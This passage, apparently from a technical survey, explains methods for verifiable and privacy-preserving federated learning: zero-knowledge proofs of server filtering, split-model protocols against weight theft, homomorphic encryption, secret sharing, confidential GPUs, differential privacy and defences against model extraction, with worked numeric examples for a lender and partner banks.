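The server can also be the prover. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system in which the server filters out suspicious updates and proves that it followed the rules, without revealing which participants it rejected or how many.

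Suppose banks A, B and C propose changes of 20, 8 and −90 thousandths to the income weight.

1. Each bank scales its update to a standard length. On a public board where no one can alter them, it publishes Pedersen commitments to the scaled update and to the original length. It also gives the server the values behind the commitments.
2. The server checks that each scaled update has the standard length, so that a huge one can't dominate the comparison, and compares each with their average. It accepts A and B, which point in the same direction as the average, and rejects C.
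3. It commits to a 1 for each accepted bank and a 0 for each rejected one, restores the original lengths and computes 1 × 20 + 1 × 8 + 0 × (−90) = 28.
4. It divides by the number of accepted banks, 2, and publishes the result, 14, with a proof that every step was correct.

Revealing the divisor m would show how many banks the server rejected, so the server keeps m secret and proves that 2 × (m × 14 − 28) lies between −m and m. This holds only if 14 is the correctly rounded average.

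Lesaignoux and colleagues assume that up to half of the participants may be malicious and that the server may try to falsify the result. But the server, which they describe as "outside the privacy boundary", reads every update, so it can use gradient inversion just as a server in basic federated averaging can.

With 100 participants and 100,000 weights, the server would need an estimated 108 seconds to generate the proofs for a round, and a verifier would need 9 seconds to check them. With 1,000 participants and a million weights, the estimates rise to 30 minutes and 14 minutes. The prototype's proofs took up hundreds of megabytes at the scales tested. These times and proof sizes might be acceptable for a few banks or hospitals that train slowly, but hardly for mobile phones.

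### How much the checks improve the model

George and colleagues simulated a simple attack on a digit classifier with 100 participants. In two of the 100 rounds, a fifth of the participants submitted a model that always answered 0. The final accuracy was 49.4% when the server rejected updates that failed the loss rule, compared with 33.1% without the rule. The simulation applied the rule directly, without generating proofs.

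Lesaignoux and colleagues had to use a filter simple enough to prove. Across six attacks and three datasets, it kept average accuracy within 2.7 percentage points of training without an attack. Their earlier filter, which is impractical to prove, did slightly better, keeping it within 1.8 points.

No rule can guarantee a good update, though. A harmful update can be small enough to pass a size limit. A bank can also commit to invented loans and prove a low loss on them. George and colleagues' proof shows only that the rule holds for the committed data, not that the data is genuine.

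### What each server sees

All the designs below give every participant the global weights. They differ in what the server sees and in which parties they assume may cheat.

| Design | Who proves what | Does the server see individual updates? | Who may misbehave | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veri-CS-FL, by Wang and colleagues | participant: similarity to a benchmark | yes, from chosen participants | participants | 128 bytes per proof |
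| ZKP-FedEval, by Commey and colleagues | participant: loss below a threshold | outside its scope | participants may lie; the server may infer data from losses | 0.4–0.5 seconds for a digit classifier, with an incomplete check |
| VFEFL, by Cai and colleagues | participant: correct weighting and key share | no, normally only the weighted total | participants may cheat; the server is only curious | one search per weight to decrypt |
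| Verifiable filtering, by Lesaignoux and colleagues | server: correct filtering and averaging | yes | up to half of the participants, and the server | 108 seconds for 100 participants and 100,000 weights (estimate) |
| PoCoFL, basic, by George and colleagues | participant: loss on committed records; server: correct average | yes | participants or the server, but not together | 80 seconds per participant, 121 for the server |
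| PoCoFL, encrypted, by George and colleagues | participant: size limits; servers: correct decryption | no, unless all three servers collude | participants or servers, but not together | 2.5 seconds per participant, 31 for the servers |

The two rows for PoCoFL use different proof methods, so their times aren't directly comparable.

### Proofs for participants who already have the weights

When the server proves to the partner banks that it averaged their updates correctly, zero-knowledge can keep the proof from revealing one bank's update to the others. It doesn't hide the model's weights from the banks, because every bank already has the old weights and receives the new ones.

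In the system by Lesaignoux and colleagues, the zero-knowledge property protects the other banks' updates and the server's decisions to reject some of them. Bank B sent 8 and sees an average of 14. If B knew that the server had averaged only A and B, it could compute 2 × 14 − 8 = 20, which is A's exact update. Because the server hides its decisions, B doesn't know how many updates went into the average or whether its own was one of them. Hiding the decisions also keeps a malicious participant from learning how much it can manipulate its update before the server rejects it. B may still be able to guess some of the decisions, because the guarantee doesn't cover what can be inferred from the published average. In a large model, B could check whether the new weights lean towards its own update, which would suggest that the server had included it.

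In the basic version of PoCoFL, the server's proof protects almost nothing, because the individual updates and record counts are already in the public record that a verifier uses. The server spent 121 seconds proving the average of five participants' updates, which anyone with that record could have recomputed almost instantly and compared with the published weights. In the encrypted version, the proof protects each server's part of the key while showing that the server decrypted the total correctly.

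None of these proofs hides the global weights from the banks, because the new weights are part of the public statement and zero-knowledge protects only the witness. A server could move the new weights into the witness by publishing only a commitment to them. The banks could still check that the average was correct, but they couldn't train the next version of the model unless they could compute with weights they can't read.

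## Methods that limit what participants and users learn

Banks can train a model they can't read if each of them gets only a piece of it. Other methods encrypt the weights, divide every number between several servers, or run the training inside protected hardware. None of these methods prevents a finished model from revealing its training records or customers from copying its answers, so both problems need separate defences.

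### Splitting the model so that stolen pieces don't fit

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) considers a large language model that many strangers train together over the internet. The protocol divides the network into stages of consecutive layers and assigns each stage to several of the participants' computers, or nodes. A node receives numbers from the stage before it, runs its own layers and passes the results on, so no node holds the whole model.

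Splitting alone doesn't protect the weights for long, because an attacker can leave, rejoin under a new name and end up in a different stage. Suppose there are 16 stages with ten copies of each, and the attacker controls 0.1% of the nodes. Long and colleagues' formula implies that the attacker would almost certainly collect every stage within 10,000 steps, or about three and a half days at 30 seconds per step.

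Their remedy is to keep changing the weights without changing what the model computes. Suppose stage A ends by multiplying its numbers by a matrix V, and stage B begins by multiplying them by U, where

V = (2, 0; 1, 1) and U = (1, 1; 0, 2).

The semicolons separate the rows. If the numbers reaching V are (1, 2), they become (4, 2) between the stages and (4, 8) after U. The protocol then changes both matrices:

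1. Stage A picks a random matrix that has an inverse, say T = (0, 1; −1, 0), whose inverse is (0, −1; 1, 0), and sends both to stage B.
2. Stage A replaces V with VT = (0, 2; −1, 1).
3. Stage B replaces U with T⁻¹U = (0, −2; 1, 1).
4. Both stages delete T.

The input (1, 2) now becomes (−2, 4) between the stages, but the result is still (4, 8), because T and its inverse cancel. An attacker who copied stage A before the change and stage B after it gets the wrong result, (2, −6).

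A dishonest node can keep T instead of deleting it. If an attacker could move from stage A to stage B between one step and the next, it would know the only matrix it needed. The protocol makes new nodes wait two steps so the attacker misses at least one change. For a model with a billion weights, the missing matrix has about 4 million entries.

Most language models also have skip connections, which carry data past some of the layers. These make some weights in each stage depend on the random matrices at both ends of the stage. Long and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need all the stages within three consecutive steps. In the example with 16 stages, the chance of this within 10,000 steps is less than 1 in 10²⁰.

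That estimate seems too optimistic for a finished model, whose weights change only through the random matrices. An attacker who obtains stage B on two different days could compare the copies, work out how they differ, and then join stages A and B from the first day to stages B and C from the second. The attacker would need each neighbouring pair at about the same time, but not all 16 stages at once. Long and colleagues give a formula for this weaker condition, which they apply to networks without skip connections. In the example, the formula puts the attacker's chance above 99%. Keeping each node in the same stage when it rejoins, which they also recommend, would make the attack harder. Ongoing training would too, because it would also change the weights between the two days.

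### What the split costs and how an attacker might repair the pieces

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 random matrices in turn to two small open language models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.01. In 16-bit arithmetic, accumulated rounding errors made the models useless unless the nodes kept a more precise copy of the weights and rounded from that.

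Changing the matrices every 30 seconds added about 3% to the Llama model's response time and 10% to its memory use. Changing them every 100 training steps added 1.6% to training time, and the models reached almost exactly the same loss as ordinary ones. The method restricts the choice of optimizer. Adam, a very common one, keeps averages of squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs that the nodes would need to convert those averages. Long and colleagues used Muon instead.

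An attacker who copied all the stages, but at different times, can try to repair the model by training it further. For the Llama model, this took at least 60% of the training needed to bring a new model to the same perplexity. That would deter most attackers, since anyone who can afford 60% of the training can probably afford all of it. But the figure comes from fine-tuning the stitched weights of a fairly small model. An attacker might need less training if they froze the stolen weights and trained only the missing matrices between stages, which have far fewer entries.

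An attacker can make an exact repair if the same inputs pass through the network before and after the change. In the small example, the attacker sees (4, 2) turn into (−2, 4). If a second input gives (2, 0) before the change and (0, 2) after it, the attacker can solve for all four entries of T. Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent. The protocol would have to guard against attackers who are also customers, since a customer can send the same text twice.

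The method assumes that most participants are honest and that an attacker controls only a small share of the nodes. Long and colleagues tested it only in simulations on a single machine. They work for Pluralis Research, which builds networks of this kind, so attempts by independent researchers to break the method would be valuable.

The method would suit the lender poorly. With only three partner banks, each would hold a large share of the model, and the protocol isn't meant to keep training data private. The method also makes audits harder. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can inspect the full set of weights for safety problems. A proof of accuracy would need cooperation from the parties running every stage, because no single party has the whole witness. The method also doesn't stop customers from using the model's answers to copy it.

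### Training on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the first training example, a server could hold an encrypted income weight of 2 and an encrypted gradient of −0.25 and compute an encrypted updated weight of 2.025 without reading any of the three. Encrypted numbers can be multiplied only a limited number of times in a row before the server has to refresh them, a slow operation called bootstrapping.

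In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) trained a handwritten-digit classifier this way. The images, labels, weights and gradients stayed encrypted, while the architecture and training settings were public. Ten passes over 4,800 downscaled images took 49 minutes on one graphics card. The classifier reached 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% for the same training without encryption.

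Encryption thus barely reduces accuracy but makes training much slower. The network has only about 6,800 weights, yet each update took about 3 seconds, even after moving the bootstrapping onto the graphics card had made training 49 times faster than Mihara's version for ordinary processors. Training a large language model this way is far from feasible. Some systems save time by encrypting only part of a network. *PrivDNN* (2026) describes a system that does this for predictions and cuts the time by about a factor of ten, but the unencrypted weights remain readable.

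In Mihara's system, one party holds the key and decrypts the finished model. If the lender held it, the partner banks couldn't read the weights, but the lender could decrypt any of the banks' records it obtained. Splitting the key among several parties, as George and colleagues do in the encrypted version of PoCoFL, prevents this unless all of them collude. Mihara also assumes that the server computes correctly. Encryption doesn't check this, so the banks would also need a proof of it.

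### The lattice results of November 2026

Mihara's encryption relies on the difficulty of Ring-LWE, the problem of recovering a secret from slightly wrong equations with a special algebraic structure. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of this problem much faster than cryptographers had thought possible, at least for very large instances. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that Ring-LWE no longer counts as hard for quantum computers, although the attack is impractical.

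A group of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, examined the results in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic told the group that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers. The quantum attack's running time grows roughly as

n^(c · log n),

where n is the degree of the ring, a measure of its size, and c is a constant. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected, but the starting point is enormous. Even for the smallest versions of the US encryption standards, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few.

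Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the attack needs extremely large degrees, while the standards use 256 to 1,024. Encrypted training uses the same family of rings at much larger degrees. Mihara tested bootstrapping at 65,536, and one experiment in *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) used 131,072. The new attack should therefore compare better with older attacks when the target is encrypted training than when it is one of the standards.

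The new attack still doesn't seem to threaten encrypted training today. The experiment at degree 131,072 aimed for 128-bit security, meaning that the best known attack should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The new attack weakens such a system only if it needs fewer steps than that, but the number it needs rises with the degree, so it probably needs vastly more. This is an extrapolation from the figures for the standards, because CIRG doesn't discuss homomorphic encryption. However, CIRG expects the attack to improve, and it mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

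As with old proofs, the main risk is to the borrowers' records, which someone could store in encrypted form now and decrypt decades later.

In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) also reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and said they were unrelated to the lattice papers. If these weaknesses extend to the discrete logarithm problem, Pedersen commitments would no longer be binding, but they would still hide the weights.

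### Secret sharing and protected hardware

Secret sharing divides each number between servers that don't trust one another. One server might store 61 and another 41 for the income weight. The sum is 102, which leaves remainder 2 after division by 100, while either number alone is random. To add two hidden numbers, each server adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder, because

(a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁) = a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₁b₁,

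and neither server has both halves of the two middle terms. The servers have to exchange messages to compute them.

Many systems avoid most of these exchanges by making the weights public and hiding only the inputs. In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), for example, each server multiplies its shares by the public weights without contacting the other. This doesn't work when the weights are secret too, as the lender would want. According to *Federated Inference* (2026), predictions on secret-shared numbers take about 50 to 200 times as long as ordinary ones even before network delays, and training involves more computation than prediction. The lender could run one server and the partner banks the other. After training, the banks would send the lender their shares of the weights, and only the lender could read the model. But if the two servers pooled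 their shares during training, they could read everything.

Protected hardware is much faster. The processor encrypts a program's memory so that the owner of the machine can't read it. It also produces a signed report of which program is running. The lender and the banks could check this report before sending in the scorer and the loan records. The program would train the model and return the weights only to the lender. A regulator could also run its accuracy test inside such a machine and see only the score.

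Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a speed loss of about 1% to 3% when a well-configured system ran language models, and 30% to 40% with standard software settings. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but even the higher figures are much smaller than a 50-fold slowdown. Of the three methods that keep the weights unreadable throughout training, only hardware currently looks practical for large language models.

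It also requires the most trust, because a flaw in the chips would expose both the weights and the records. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes such gaps in NVIDIA's H100, which doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other processors. The later B100 encrypts both. Encrypting memory also doesn't necessarily hide how a program uses the cache, so the attack on provers described earlier is still a concern.

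### Protecting the training records

The lender's finished scorer may reveal something about the borrowers in its training data, however well the lender protected the training itself. Differential privacy limits this. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε limits how much one record can change the chance of a result, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1, a result that had a 10% chance without a borrower's record has at most about a 27% chance with it, plus δ, because e^ε is about 2.7. Someone who studies the model therefore can't become very confident that the borrower was in the data.

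To achieve this, the lender first limits the length of each record's gradient. The first applicant's gradient was (−0.25, −0.5, −0.5) for the features and −0.5 for the offset, a vector of length 0.90. With a limit of 0.5, the lender shrinks it to (−0.14, −0.28, −0.28) and −0.28. It then adds up the limited gradients in the batch and adds enough random noise to hide any one of them. A smaller ε requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

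In federated learning, if the server adds the noise after receiving the updates, this limits what outsiders can learn, but the server can still try gradient inversion. If each bank adds noise to its own update before sending it, the server sees only noisy updates, but their total contains more noise.

Differential privacy doesn't protect the weights, because the formula limits the influence of a single record but doesn't restrict who may see the result. The lender could publish all its weights and still satisfy the formula. If the noise moved the income weight from 2 to 2.07, the four queries that extract the toy scorer would recover 2.07.

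A borrower can't tell from a finished model whether the lender really added the noise. Confidential-DPproof, which Shamsabadi and colleagues published in 2024, addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof that the owner trained the model with differential privacy. The proof has to cover the noise as well as the training steps, since an owner that chose its own noise could choose zero. The two parts do separate jobs:

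- The noise protects borrowers from anyone who obtains the model, including someone who steals the weights.
- The proof shows the regulator that the owner added the noise, without revealing the weights or the records.

The proof would still be valid if the owner later published the model. If the owner was honest, the noise would protect the borrowers just as well without a proof.

Luck and colleagues rate Confidential-DPproof as vulnerable to forged training data. This is a concern partly because the guarantee applies to each record, not to each person. If the lender entered one borrower ten times, the factor of 2.7 could rise to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the proof would still be correct.

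Encryption and differential privacy can also work together. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* describes training on encrypted data with differential privacy at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The encryption hides the records during training, and the noise added for differential privacy limits what the decrypted model reveals. Extending the guarantees to general neural networks is still an open problem.

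### Slowing down people who copy the answers

A limit on queries works much better against exact extraction than against functional extraction. A limit of 10,000 would stop the attack by Ito and colleagues, which needs billions of queries. But the most efficient attack in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) needs fewer than 10,000 labels to copy an image classifier when the attacker has plenty of images from the same field. An attacker with only synthetic images needs 2 to 20 million queries. No useful limit would protect the toy scorer, which can be extracted with four queries.

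An attacker can also spread its queries over many accounts, as in the campaigns Anthropic described. A query limit therefore works only if the provider knows who its customers are, which is easier for a lender that checks identities anyway.

Returning labels without scores is the usual way to make answers coarser. This slows exact attacks, but four of the six attacks that Dziedzic and colleagues compare need only labels. The defence is harder to apply to a language model, because customers pay for the full text, which is also what a copycat trains on.

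Detection depends on attackers behaving differently from customers. PRADA, an early detector, measures the distances between one customer's queries, since synthetic queries often lie unusually close together. According to Dziedzic and colleagues, it fails against attackers who use only natural images, and some later detectors need samples of the attacker's data in advance. Anthropic's accusations are more recent evidence that a provider can detect large-scale copying, though in that case only after millions of exchanges.

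Dziedzic and colleagues propose to increase the computation needed to copy a model by making the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The computer has to find a string whose hash begins with a certain number of zero bits. Each additional zero doubles the average work, while the server can check the solution with a single hash.

The provider sets the difficulty of the puzzles by estimating how much a customer has learned so far. It trains many models on separate parts of its data, has them vote on each query, and counts a query as more revealing when they disagree. In tests on image classifiers, this estimate rose up to seven times faster for attackers than for ordinary customers. The puzzles increased the computation needed for some attacks by up to 100 times, and at most doubled it for ordinary customers.

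The customer still gets the exact answer, so this defence, unlike secretly changing some of the answers, is compatible with proofs of inference. But the estimate of how suspicious a customer is starts again with each new account, and a rich competitor might pay 100 times the price. Someone who distils a language model with ordinary-looking questions may also not seem suspicious enough to get the hard puzzles.

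The table compares these methods, along with zero-knowledge proofs and secure aggregation. A dash means the method has little or no effect on that channel.

| Method | Verifier would need the weights | Participants receive the weights | Server reads updates | Finished model reveals training records | Customers copy the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs alone | closes it, if the statement reveals little | — | — | — | — |
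| Secure aggregation | — | — | hides individual updates but not the total | — | — |
| Unextractable Protocol Models | — | narrows it, if attackers hold few nodes | — | — | — |
| Homomorphic encryption | — | closes it for anyone without the key | closes it, if the server has no key | — | — |
| Secret sharing | — | closes it, if the servers don't collude | closes it, if the servers don't collude | — | — |
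| Protected hardware | can close it, if the chips are secure | closes it, if the chips are secure | closes it, if the chips are secure | — | — |
| Differential privacy | — | — | narrows it, if participants add the noise | narrows it | — |
| Query limits, coarser answers, detection and puzzles | — | — | — | may slow it | slow it, least for small models |
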